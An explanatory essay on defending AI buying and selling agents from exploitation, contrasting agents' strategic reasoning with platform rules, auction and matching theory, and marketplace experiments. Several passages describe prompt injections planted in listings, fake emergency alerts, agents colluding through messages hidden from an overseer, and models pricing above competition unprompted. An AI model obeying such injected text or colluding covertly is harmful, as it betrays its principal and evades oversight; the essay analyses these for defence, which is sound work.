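# Protecting AI agents from exploitation: strategic skill in the agent or controls in the platform

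## What would it mean to put the defence in the agent or in the platform?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as searching for a product, negotiating a price or making a payment. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Agents increasingly deal with other agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) describes trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and personal assistants that arrange appointments between their users. When two agents serve different principals, one may exploit the other by using its errors, ignorance or predictable behaviour to gain at its expense. There are two broad views of where the protection against this should sit. One puts it in the agent, as skill in reasoning about the incentives and likely moves of others. The other puts it in the platform,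 meaning the marketplace, network or payment system through which agents meet, along with its operator.

Suppose a buyer asks her agent to find a used laptop for at most $650. The agent finds a listing on a resale marketplace, where the seller's agent answers its questions. The seller's agent writes that the battery is new when it is actually worn. The buyer and the seller are the principals, and the marketplace is the platform. If the marketplace's operator admitted only agents it had tested, the buyer's agent would have some reason to trust the seller's agent. An open ecosystem does not provide that assurance, because agents built by many parties can enter without one operator vetting them all.

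Caspar Oesterheld, who studies game theory at Carnegie Mellon University, described the general form of this encounter on the podcast AXRP (2023). Two parties each build an AI system, and the systems then meet in a setting of mixed motives, where both can gain by cooperating but conflict remains possible. The laptop sale fits this description because both principals want a sale at some price but disagree about nearly everything else.

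### Five kinds of exploitation

The seller's agent can take advantage of the buyer without lying. If the buyer's agent reveals its $650 limit, or raises its offer every time the other side hesitates, the seller's agent can hold out for a higher price. The buyer then gets the laptop she was promised but pays too much for it. This is a poor bargain, the mildest kind of exploitation. The second kind is a false claim, such as the one about the new battery.

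Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The laptop listing might contain a line telling any agent that reads it to skip all comparisons and pay at once. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call an attack direct when the user types the instruction and indirect when it sits in a document or web page that the agent processes, like the laptop listing. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher and a member of OpenAI's board, said in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025) that he could not yet let an AI system answer his email. A stranger's message might tell it to ignore its instructions and send out his private emails. In a simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found smaller models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b significantly vulnerable to such attacks.

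A seller can also lie about who is selling. He may pose as an established shop, or open thirty accounts that praise one another to inflate his standing in the marketplace's reputation system. This system is the public record of ratings or complaints that affects whom others trade with. The fifth kind is collusion, in which participants who should be competing coordinate at the expense of others. For example, five sellers' agents might all hold the price of a worn laptop at $600.

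(Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use the word "exploitation" more narrowly. For them it covers agents that use an advantage in computing power, data or trust to get costly work out of their peers without fair pay, and they list collusion separately.)

Poor bargains, false claims and collusion are strategic problems because everyone involved chooses moves based on what they expect to gain. Game theory describes such choices. A buyer's agent that sees how much a seller earns by lying has a reason to doubt the seller's claim about the battery. This reasoning helps less against collusion, because the agent may work out that the five sellers are coordinating and still find no cheaper laptop.

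Prompt injection and false identities are security failures, and knowledge of game theory does not address them. A successful injection replaces the instructions the agent reasons from, so its bargaining skill no longer serves its principal. An agent that understands incentives can see that a seller would profit from thirty accounts, but identifying those accounts takes evidence such as a credential or a payment record, which is often poor. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most current deployments let agents reuse the login of a human or an existing service. Once several agents have passed a task along, an investigator may be unable to establish which of them acted.

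The two groups overlap. Colluding agents need to communicate, and they may be able to do it secretly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid messages in small changes of wording while an equally capable overseer read everything they wrote. Price-fixing through such messages is a strategic problem that also involves a security failure.

### The sale as a game

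Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes any such situation by its players, the strategies open to each, the payoffs, and the information each player has.

Suppose the laptop, with its worn battery, is worth $400 to the seller and $500 to the buyer. A sale creates a total gain, or surplus, of $100, which the price divides between them. At an honest price of $450, each side gains $50. The false claim allows the seller's agent to charge $600. The buyer's agent can trust the description and buy, spend $20 on an inspection and buy only if the description is accurate, or decline.

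| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent describes honestly | Seller's agent describes falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Buys on the description | buyer +50, seller +50 | buyer −100, seller +200 |
| Inspects first | buyer +30, seller +50 | buyer −20, seller 0 |
| Declines | buyer 0, seller 0 | buyer 0, seller 0 |

Each number is a payoff, the amount one side gains or loses from a pair of choices. The lie creates no value. The payoffs in the top right cell still add up to $100, so the seller's extra gain comes from the buyer.

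A best response is the choice that gives the best result against a given choice by the other side. The buyer's agent does best to buy at once if the description is honest and to decline if it is false. The seller's agent does best to lie if the buyer never inspects and to tell the truth if the buyer always does. It therefore has no dominant strategy, that is, no action that is at least as good as any other whatever the other participants do.

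An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. The bottom right cell is an equilibrium in which the seller's agent lies, the buyer's agent declines, and the whole surplus is lost.

The game has a better equilibrium, but it requires both agents to be unpredictable. Suppose the buyer's agent skips the inspection one time in four. A lie then earns the seller an average of $50 (a quarter of $200), the same as honesty. Suppose also that one description in five is false. Buying unseen then earns the buyer an average of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = $20, and inspecting earns her 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = $20 as well. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The buyer averages $20 and the seller $50, while inspections and failed sales use up the remaining $30. This is roughly what strategic skill can do for the buyer in this example. It turns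 a loss of $100 into an average gain of $20, which is still less than the $50 she would make if she could rely on the description.

Suppose the marketplace now fines every false listing $200, whether or not anyone buys. Honesty becomes the better choice for the seller's agent in every row of the table, which makes it the dominant strategy. Any fine above $150 would have the same effect. The buyer's agent then needs very little skill, because it can buy based on the description. Nobody pays for inspections, and each side gets $50. This result assumes that the operator catches every lie and collects every fine, and that the seller's agent takes the fine into account when it writes the listing. A real marketplace may not meet these assumptions.

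### What each defence consists of

Game-theoretic awareness is an agent's ability to see that others act on their own incentives, predict their moves and choose its own accordingly. It helps to treat this as three abilities, since an agent might have one without the others. The first is knowing the rules and incentives, for instance that this marketplace gives no refunds, so a seller keeps whatever it earns by lying. The second is modelling the counterpart, which means judging what this particular seller's agent knows and will probably do. The third is acting on that model. An agent that can explain why the seller might lie but still pays $600 is not protected by its explanation.

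An agent can model its counterpart to exploit it as well as to defend itself. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe work on M-FOS, a program that learns over many repeated games how its opponents adapt and then steers them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, M-FOS scored higher than it would have through mutual cooperation.

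Language-model agents fit the theory only loosely. Hao and colleagues point out that these agents' possible moves are pieces of text, an open-ended set, whereas the table above has three rows. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that standard economics describes AI systems well to the extent that developers build them to achieve objectives given the available actions and information, which is also how economists model a decision-maker. But the methods developers use can push behaviour away from what the theory predicts. One has to test whether a given agent would arrive at the mixed strategy in the laptop example.

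A platform-level control is a rule, check, penalty or limit that applies to an agent regardless of the agent's reasoning. There are four main types.

- Market rules settle what participants can do and what follows from it. Economists call such a set of rules, which turns actions like bids or listings into outcomes and payments, a mechanism. The marketplace could require every laptop listing to carry a battery reading from a diagnostic tool, and the seller's agent would then have no battery claim to invent. When following the intended strategy is also the best choice for each participant, the mechanism is incentive compatible.
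- Penalties leave the lie possible and make it expensive. The operator can fine a seller, exclude him, or make him put a deposit in escrow, where a third party holds the money and releases or keeps it according to a stated condition.
- Identity and payment checks tie an account to a real person or firm and restrict what an agent can spend.
- Monitoring is the operator's own watch over messages and transactions. Penalties depend on it, since nobody can fine a lie that nobody has noticed.

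Identity and payment checks matter most for the security failures. If an injected instruction takes over the buyer's agent completely, the agent's own judgement no longer protects the buyer, but a spending limit that the payment system enforces still limits the loss.

### The case for each side

The buyer can choose her own agent but not the seller's, which is the plainest reason to want the skill in the agent. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give a theoretical reason to invest in that skill. They call for new work on the foundations of game theory because AI agents differ from the players studied so far. A developer can copy an agent, publish its code, or run it in simulation before a deal. Their example is the trust game, which resembles the laptop sale. One player may send $10 to another, the sum triples to $30 on the way, and the receiver may send back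 any amount of it. On the standard analysis the receiver would keep everything, so the sender, foreseeing this, sends nothing. But if the receiver is an AI agent that might, for all it can tell, be running inside the sender's simulation, it has a reason to pay back a good amount, because its answer there decides whether it receives real money later. Conitzer and Oesterheld think a theory of how the agent itself should reason in such cases would be valuable in practice, but they acknowledge that much of it does not exist yet. Their subject is cooperation more than self-defence, though both require predicting a counterpart and acting on the prediction. Kolter also looks to the agent for part of the answer. He favours models that resist manipulation, and he reported progress on them while conceding that nobody yet knew how to fix prompt injection. He also favours guard rails around the actions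 an agent may take.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also supply one of the better arguments for putting the defence in the platform. Two agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker part, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. Both care almost entirely about the overall quality, but the one who chooses the lower level gets a small bonus. If both choose 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 scores 10, and the same incentive to undercut applies at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is 0 for both, with a score of 2 each. Better reasoning would not help, because reasoning is what leads the agents to 0, so somebody has to change the payoffs. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) ask which environments make compliance an agent's best response, because they doubt that training and written instructions will hold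 once an agent finds it useful to break them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the design of the market the primary layer of defence. *AI Mediators* (2025) starts from the familiar result that self-interested agents can produce market failures, and treats those failures as avoidable. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concludes that guardrails must be in place in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and a human will often be unable to step in.

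Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe system, which is a reason not to rely on the agent alone. Monitoring can also fail, because coordination between agents can look just like ordinary traffic, even to an overseer who reads every message. For threats that nobody can detect, they want designers to set an explicit upper bound on the harm. In the laptop sale, the buyer could ask her bank to refuse any payment above $650.

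## Can market rules be written so that an agent needs no strategy to be safe?

The fine in the laptop example made honesty the seller's best choice on the assumption that the operator caught every lie. Strategy-proof rules don't depend on detecting lies. They set outcomes and payments so that honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every participant. An agent with no strategic skill is safe under these rules in a limited sense. Rivals can still outbid it, but they can't put it in a position where lying would have served it better.

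### Two auctions

An agent bids in a sealed auction for an item worth $100 to its principal. It knows nothing about auctions, so it bids the full $100. Its one rival bids $80. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the agent pays $100 and gains nothing. In a second-price auction the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the same agent pays $80 and gains $20.

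A skilled agent would bid less than $100 in the first-price auction, but how much less depends on the rival. If it knew about the rival's $80 bid, it would bid just above that; otherwise, it could use auction theory. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formula for bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. With n bidders, each should bid (n − 1)/n of its value. With one rival, the bid is $50, which would have lost this auction. The formula describes an equilibrium, so it gives the right bid only if the agent knows the number of bidders and the range of values, and the rival follows the formula too.

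None of this matters in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest rival bid, r. For an agent that values the item at $100, if r is below $100, bidding $100 wins and gains 100 − r. Any other winning bid gains the same amount because the agent's bid doesn't affect the price, and a bid below r gains nothing. If r is above $100, bidding $100 loses the auction and costs nothing, while any winning bid results in a loss of r − 100. Bidding $100 is therefore at least as good as any alternative, whatever the rivals bid. William Vickrey published this argument in 1961.

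Mistakes also cost little under this rule. An agent that bids $90 by mistake loses something only if r falls between $90 and $100. In the first-price auction, by contrast, a winning agent pays every extra dollar it bids.

### School places

Rules can also protect an honest participant in markets without payments. In one example, schools A, B and C have one seat each, and students S, T and U all prefer A to B and B to C. U has priority at A, while B ranks S first, T second and U third.

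The Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools once used, permanently assigns each seat to the highest-ranked student among those who list the school first, before it considers second choices. If all three families list the schools honestly, A takes U in the first round, B takes S in the second, and T goes to C. Now suppose that T's parents study the rules and list B first. A again takes U, but B takes T, its only applicant in the first round. When S applies to B in the second round, the seat is gone, so S ends up at C. By lying, T has taken the seat that S would have had if both had been honest, although B ranks S above T.

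Deferred acceptance differs only in that a school holds its best applicant provisionally until all the rejections have stopped. T applies to B first, and B holds the seat for T. A rejects S in favour of U. S then applies to B, which prefers S and drops T. No list that T's parents could submit changes S's result, because U will take A and B will always choose S over T. S's parents therefore do not need to know about T or whether T's parents are acting strategically.

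Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, analysed the Boston mechanism with a mix of sincere students, who report their true preferences, and sophisticated students, who play a best response. The equilibrium outcomes are the same as those of an altered market in which sincere students have lost their priority to sophisticated ones, as S did to T. The paper also shows that sophisticated students do at least as well in the best equilibrium of the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, so they have a reason to defend the manipulable rule.

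*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, by Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, found that many students left without a place could have got into one of the schools they listed if their parents had used a different strategy. Fairness to these families was a critical argument in Boston's decision to switch mechanisms.

Switching to a strategy-proof rule such as deferred acceptance removes the reward for outwitting others, but it does not make every naive participant better off. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) studies large random markets in which schools have only coarse priorities, so many applicants tie. In those markets, many sincere students prefer the Boston mechanism, and many sophisticated students prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere, provided that others know they are.

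### Moving the strategy into the rules

The revelation principle shows how general this approach is. For any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, an operator could ask each participant for its private information and then play that participant's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. If a participant could gain by lying to this operator, it could also have gained by deviating in the original mechanism, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. So honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it leads to the same outcomes.

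In the first-price auction with two bidders, for example, an operator could ask each agent for its true value and enter half of it as the bid. An agent that reports $100 would then bid $50 without needing the formula, because the platform supplies the strategic skill.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the equilibrium. In the converted first-price auction, reporting its true value is an agent's best choice only if its rival does the same and the operator has the range of values right. The second-price auction needs neither condition. Agents must also trust the operator with their true values, which it might misuse.

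Another problem is that an agent may not see that honesty is safe, even if a theorem proves it, and may do worse by trying something clever. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), an essay by the economist Shengwu Li, points out that economists sometimes treat a mechanism as a metaphor for everyday dealings. Participants then don't need to understand that honesty is best, because they never face the mechanism. That understanding matters when an agent has to read a set of rules and submit a number.

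### Seeing that honesty is safe

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, asked which rules let a limited reasoner recognise that honesty is the best strategy. He compares honesty with each deviation from the first point where the two call for different actions. Honesty is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome from that point is always at least as good as the deviation's best.

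The sealed second-price auction fails this test. For an agent that values the item at $100, an honest bid gains zero at worst, while a $90 bid gains $100 at best, if everyone else bids nothing. Comparing these two outcomes therefore does not show that honest bidding is safe. The agent has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, as in the proof above.

An ascending clock auction passes this test. The price rises from zero, each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave, and the last one left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the agent. At a price of $60, leaving guarantees a gain of zero, while staying and planning to leave at $100 gives zero at worst. Once the price has passed $100, leaving still gives zero and winning means a loss, so at neither point does the agent need to think about its rivals.

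People bid more accurately in clock auctions than in sealed ones. Shah and colleagues estimate from the published averages of several laboratory experiments that bids missed the correct amount by 9.3% on average in a sealed second-price auction and by 3.5% in a clock auction where bidders could see rivals leave. Economists disagree about the reason. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) examines a "passive clock" auction, in which bidders see a clock but the rules remain those of the sealed auction. Li's theory predicts no improvement from this, yet the display alone removed about half of the difference. Letting people bid step by step added another 12%, which was not statistically significant. If that is right, much of the benefit comes from prompting bidders to compare one price with the next, and a platform could get that benefit by changing what it displays.

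*Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* ranks market rules by how much strategic reasoning they make unnecessary. Under strategy-proof rules, a participant doesn't need to predict what others will do. Under obviously strategy-proof rules, it also doesn't need to reason through hypothetical cases, and under a still stricter class, it doesn't need to look ahead to its own later moves either.

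Each step narrows what a designer can achieve. In *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, Pycia and Troyan (2016) proved that without payments, only one rule is obviously strategy-proof, treats participants symmetrically and leaves no way to make one participant better off without making another worse off. That rule draws the participants in random order and lets each pick its favourite from what remains. In the school example, any family would find this lottery easy to play, but it would ignore U's priority at A and S's priority at B.

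### How language models play these rules

An honest strategy protects an agent only if the agent follows it. Shah and colleagues had several language models bid in groups of three and measured how far their bids were from the theoretically correct ones. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. In the last column, the item is worth the same amount to every bidder, but each has only a rough estimate of that amount.

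| Bidder | First-price | Second-price | Second-price, shared unknown value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (rebuilt from published averages) | 24.8 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 32.3 |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came about three times closer to the correct bid under the second-price rule than under the first-price rule. Llama-3-8B, a small model, did worse under the second-price rule, so a strategy-proof rule does not protect an agent that cannot follow it. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, bid almost perfectly in both private-value auctions and gained nothing from the safer rule. But the experiment supplied the facts that the first-price formula needs, such as the number of rivals. Real markets seldom supply them, so the second-price rule would still help a capable agent there.

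*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) examines why the older models fail to bid their true value. In a sealed second-price auction with values between $0 and $49, Gemma 3 27B bid an average of $5.30 below its value, GPT-4o $3.30, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60 and Claude 3.5 Haiku $0.50. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but has no benefit in a second-price one. GPT-4o stated this intention in 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans, so the payment rule hardly affected how often it planned to underbid. In a rising-clock auction, the average gap shrank to $0.30 for Gemma and $0.50 for GPT-4o.

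Wording also made a difference. Adding an explanation that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to consider what their rivals would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. The second result suggests that more strategic thinking does not always help. When a dominant strategy exists, the right bid does not depend on beliefs about rivals, and the prompt gave the models a reason to depart from it. Both effects are tentative because neither is statistically significant in Zhu and colleagues' strictest check, which compares results across only four models.

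Newer models have mostly closed this gap. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of only $0.03 under the ordinary description of the rules. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the description of the same auction, telling each bidder that the others' bids set a "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its true value before, now had an average error of $8.70. In 145 of its plans, it derived the formula for a first-price auction and wrongly applied it to this one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. The mistake caused Claude's principal to miss items it should have won, but not to overpay. The result shows that a capable agent's safety can depend on how the operator phrases a rule.

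Results for school-choice rules are similar. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash applied for five places. Everyone's preferences were public, which makes manipulation easiest. In the settings comparable to a human experiment, 95% of the agents' reports under deferred acceptance were honest, against about 55% of people's. The agents were honest far less often under the Boston mechanism, where lying can get an applicant a better place, so they were responding at least roughly to the incentives.

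They did so less consistently under top trading cycles, another strategy-proof rule, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities with one another. Gemini's honesty there mostly lay between 70% and 90%. Calling the applicants job seekers instead of students also lowered honesty a little, although the rules were the same. Deferred acceptance still produced better results than free negotiation. Hoshino and colleagues counted how often a trial ended with no applicant and place that would both have preferred each other. This happened in at most 60% of trials in any setting when agents met in random pairs and negotiated freely, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance.

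An agent's valuation can shift with the wording of its prompt, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that truthful reporting is then not a dominant strategy under some choice of prompts. The problem seems to lie more in agents than in auctions. If an item is worth $100 to the principal, $100 is still the best bid to submit. But if a seller's text has persuaded the agent that the item is worth $150, the agent will report $150 in good faith, and no payment rule corrects that error.

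### Where honest play stops being safe

The second-price proof assumes the agent knows what the item is worth to its principal. A false description breaks that assumption. Suppose the laptop seller holds a second-price auction and claims the worn battery is new. The buyer's agent believes the claim and bids $650, a second deceived agent bids $600, and the buyer pays $600 for a laptop worth $500 to her. She loses $100, just as she did in the original sale.

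Even when nobody lies, an agent can overpay for an item that is worth the same unknown amount to everyone. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, so winning is a sign of having overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse. To allow for it, an agent has to bid below its own estimate, which takes the kind of reasoning that the rule was meant to make unnecessary. GPT-5-mini's average error rose from 0.2% to 14.8% in these auctions.

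False names are a different problem. When an auction sells several items at once, the general form of the second-price rule allocates them to maximize the total reported value. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the reported value the others get. Honest bidding is dominant as long as each bidder has one account. Suppose a left and a right loudspeaker are for sale. An honest agent values the pair at $100 and a single speaker at nothing, and a rival values the pair at $80. With honest bids, the agent wins and pays $80.

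Now the rival opens two accounts. One bids $100 for the left speaker alone and the other bids $100 for the right one. Their total of $200 beats the agent's $100, so the accounts win both speakers. Without the left account, the remaining bidders could get at most $100 of reported value from the speakers. With it, they still get $100, all of it from the right account. The left account therefore takes no value from the other bidders and pays nothing. The same holds for the right account, so the rival gets both speakers for free.

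Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara described this kind of fraud in 2004. They proved that no auction for bundles of items can both resist false names and always give the items to those who value them most. More strategic skill would not have helped the honest agent, which would have had to bid more than $200 for a pair worth $100. Preventing the fraud requires other rules or identity checks. In a single-item auction, a buyer gains nothing from extra accounts, but a seller might. In the first example, a fake bid of $99 would have raised the agent's price from $80 to $99, and an operator that can see the sealed bids could place such a bid itself.

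Strategy-proofness also covers only participants who deviate alone. If the rival with the $80 bid agreed to stay away, the agent would pay nothing and the seller would bear the loss. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) cites cases in which language models reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude. The survey notes that classical definitions of coalition resistance do not cover this behavior.

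Some limits hold even when everyone has one account and acts alone. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved one such limit for group decisions. If a rule can select any of three or more outcomes, and participants may rank these in any order, then only a dictatorship (a rule that always follows the same participant's wishes) is strategy-proof.

A naive agent that votes honestly can end up with its worst result. Suppose seven assistants are voting on a meeting day. Three prefer Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. Two prefer Tuesday, then Monday, then Wednesday. The last two prefer Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday. If each votes for its favourite, Monday wins with three votes, which is the worst result for the last two. If those two had voted for Tuesday instead, it would have won by four votes to three. A different voting rule would reward lying in some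 other case. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns for this reason that the truthfulness of a single-item auction is a narrower guarantee than it may look. The theorem does not apply to auctions because each bidder cares only about its own item and money, or to the school example because students care only about their own places.

A related limit is that deferred acceptance protects only the side that applies. Hoshino and colleagues cite Alvin Roth's theorem that no rule can be strategy-proof for both sides and also guarantee that no applicant and place would prefer each other to what they got. Suppose worker 1 prefers firm A and worker 2 prefers firm B, while firm A prefers worker 2 and firm B prefers worker 1. If the workers apply and everybody is honest, both workers get their favourite firm and both firms get their second choice. If firm A falsely reports that worker 1 is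 unacceptable, worker 1 applies to firm B, which drops worker 2, who then applies to firm A. Firm A gets its favourite worker by lying, a chance that a firm gives up if its agent is always honest.

The most important limit for the laptop sale concerns bargaining between one buyer and one seller. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied two parties who each know only their own value for the item, with the values drawn from overlapping ranges. They proved that no mechanism can complete every worthwhile sale if participation is voluntary, both sides act in their own interest and no outsider pays a subsidy. The revelation principle let them prove this for all mechanisms by examining only those in which both sides do best by reporting their values truthfully.

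A second-price style of rule makes honesty the dominant strategy for both sides, but it runs a deficit. The buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's, so neither side's report affects the price it faces. If the buyer values the item at $500 and the seller values it at $400, the buyer pays $400 and the seller receives $500. Someone else must cover the $100 difference, which equals the entire surplus from the trade.

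The platform could instead fix a price of $450 and let each side accept or refuse. This requires no strategy or subsidy, but it loses worthwhile sales when both sides' values are above $450 or both are below it. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $200 and $700. Completing every worthwhile sale would produce an average gain of $83 per meeting, counting meetings where no sale makes sense. The fixed price produces $62.50, while the best self-financing rule produces about $70, so in this case removing the need for strategy costs about $8 per meeting.

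Under one rule that reaches $70, each side submits a price and, if the buyer's is higher, the laptop sells at the midpoint. The rule reaches $70 only in an equilibrium where both sides misreport. In that equilibrium, a buyer who values the laptop at $500 offers about $442 and a seller who values it at $400 asks about $458, so they don't trade. If the buyer's agent honestly reports $500, it gets the laptop for $479 but keeps only $21 of the $100 surplus. If the seller's agent knows that the buyer's agent always reports honestly, the seller's most profitable ask on average is $500, which leaves this buyer with no gain.

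## How do agents fare when they rely on their own judgement?

No rule makes bargaining safe for an honest agent without some drawback, so an agent in an ordinary market has to weigh claims and choose between offers itself. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market to measure how well language models do this. An assistant agent acts for each customer, and a service agent acts for each business. The assistant can search for businesses, message them, receive order proposals and pay for the one it prefers.

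The customers and businesses are all fictitious. Each customer wants either Mexican food or a contractor's services, and asks for one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The businesses differ in their prices and features. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

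Each purchase is scored by the customer's utility, U = V × F − P, where V is twice the average price of the requested items, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. For example, a meal that costs $20 on average is worth $40 to the customer. If she buys it for $18, she gains $22, but if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she asked for, she loses $18.

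The agents' results depended heavily on the market's search engine. When the search returned the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly reached the highest possible total utility. They did worse when they had to write their own queries and read through pages of ten results. Even then, all the commercial models did better than a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. Qwen3-14B, an open model, did poorly in both conditions. It sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes kept buying with no criterion for choosing.

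### Lies and instructions in the listings

In a second experiment, Bansal and colleagues had businesses put manipulative text in their own descriptions, and compared five such tactics with an honest description. A business could claim false awards, invent reviews and customer numbers, or warn of food poisoning at its rivals. The other two tactics were prompt injections. The basic one was an instruction to always choose this restaurant, and the strong one was a fake emergency alert about an E. coli outbreak and fraud investigations at competing restaurants.

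| Assistant's model | False awards, invented reviews, fear of rivals | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | almost no effect | almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | little effect | little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little effect | some effect from the strong version |
| GPT-4o | more payments to the manipulator | often all payments to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | more payments, especially for awards and reviews | often all payments to the manipulator |

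The more capable models protected their customers well on this test. With the first three models, the manipulator typically received fewer than one of three possible payments on average. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash under the strong injection, where the manipulator received an average of 1.6 payments in the restaurant market.

### The first offer wins

Sonnet 4.5 resisted every one of these tactics, but in some conditions both it and GPT-4o always accepted the first proposal they received. Every model favored the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time across markets and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case they describe, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors, a ratio of 4.5, which is below that range.

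The order of the search results mattered much less. When the search listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third one 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% of the time for contractors. The stronger models could therefore treat options evenly when they saw them together, but they failed to wait for options that had not arrived yet.

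Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible if waiting has significant drawbacks, and these rates show which proposal won, not how much the customer lost. Suppose, for example, that three sellers offer the same laptop and each price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $400 and $500. The first price to arrive averages $450, while the lowest of the three averages $425, so an agent that never waits overpays by $25 on average. It does worse if the sellers know it never waits, because the fastest seller can charge the highest price the agent will accept. A rival gains nothing by cutting its price unless it also answers sooner.

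The same bias may explain why agents did worse when they had more choice. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not improve results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list leads agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, which makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

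All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more patient. But the experiment shows that an agent can be very good at rejecting lies and still be very bad at comparing offers.

### When the other side has a better model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents' judgement in trades of real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system, and no human stepped in until the market closed.

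Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run was real, an all-Opus market in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants answered a survey before learning which run was real and how the runs differed.

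Anthropic compared items that sold in several runs to estimate how the choice of model affected the price. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was simply better at finding good opportunities.

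The people with the weaker agent hardly seemed to notice, even though the survey showed them their results from all four runs, a comparison no ordinary customer would get. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06.

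The survey is weaker evidence than the price differences. With only 28 people, it could have missed a real preference for Opus, and the 17 to 11 split leans that way. The two ends of the fairness scale stand for unfairness to opposite parties, so an average near 4 could come from many fair deals or from lopsided ones that cancel out.

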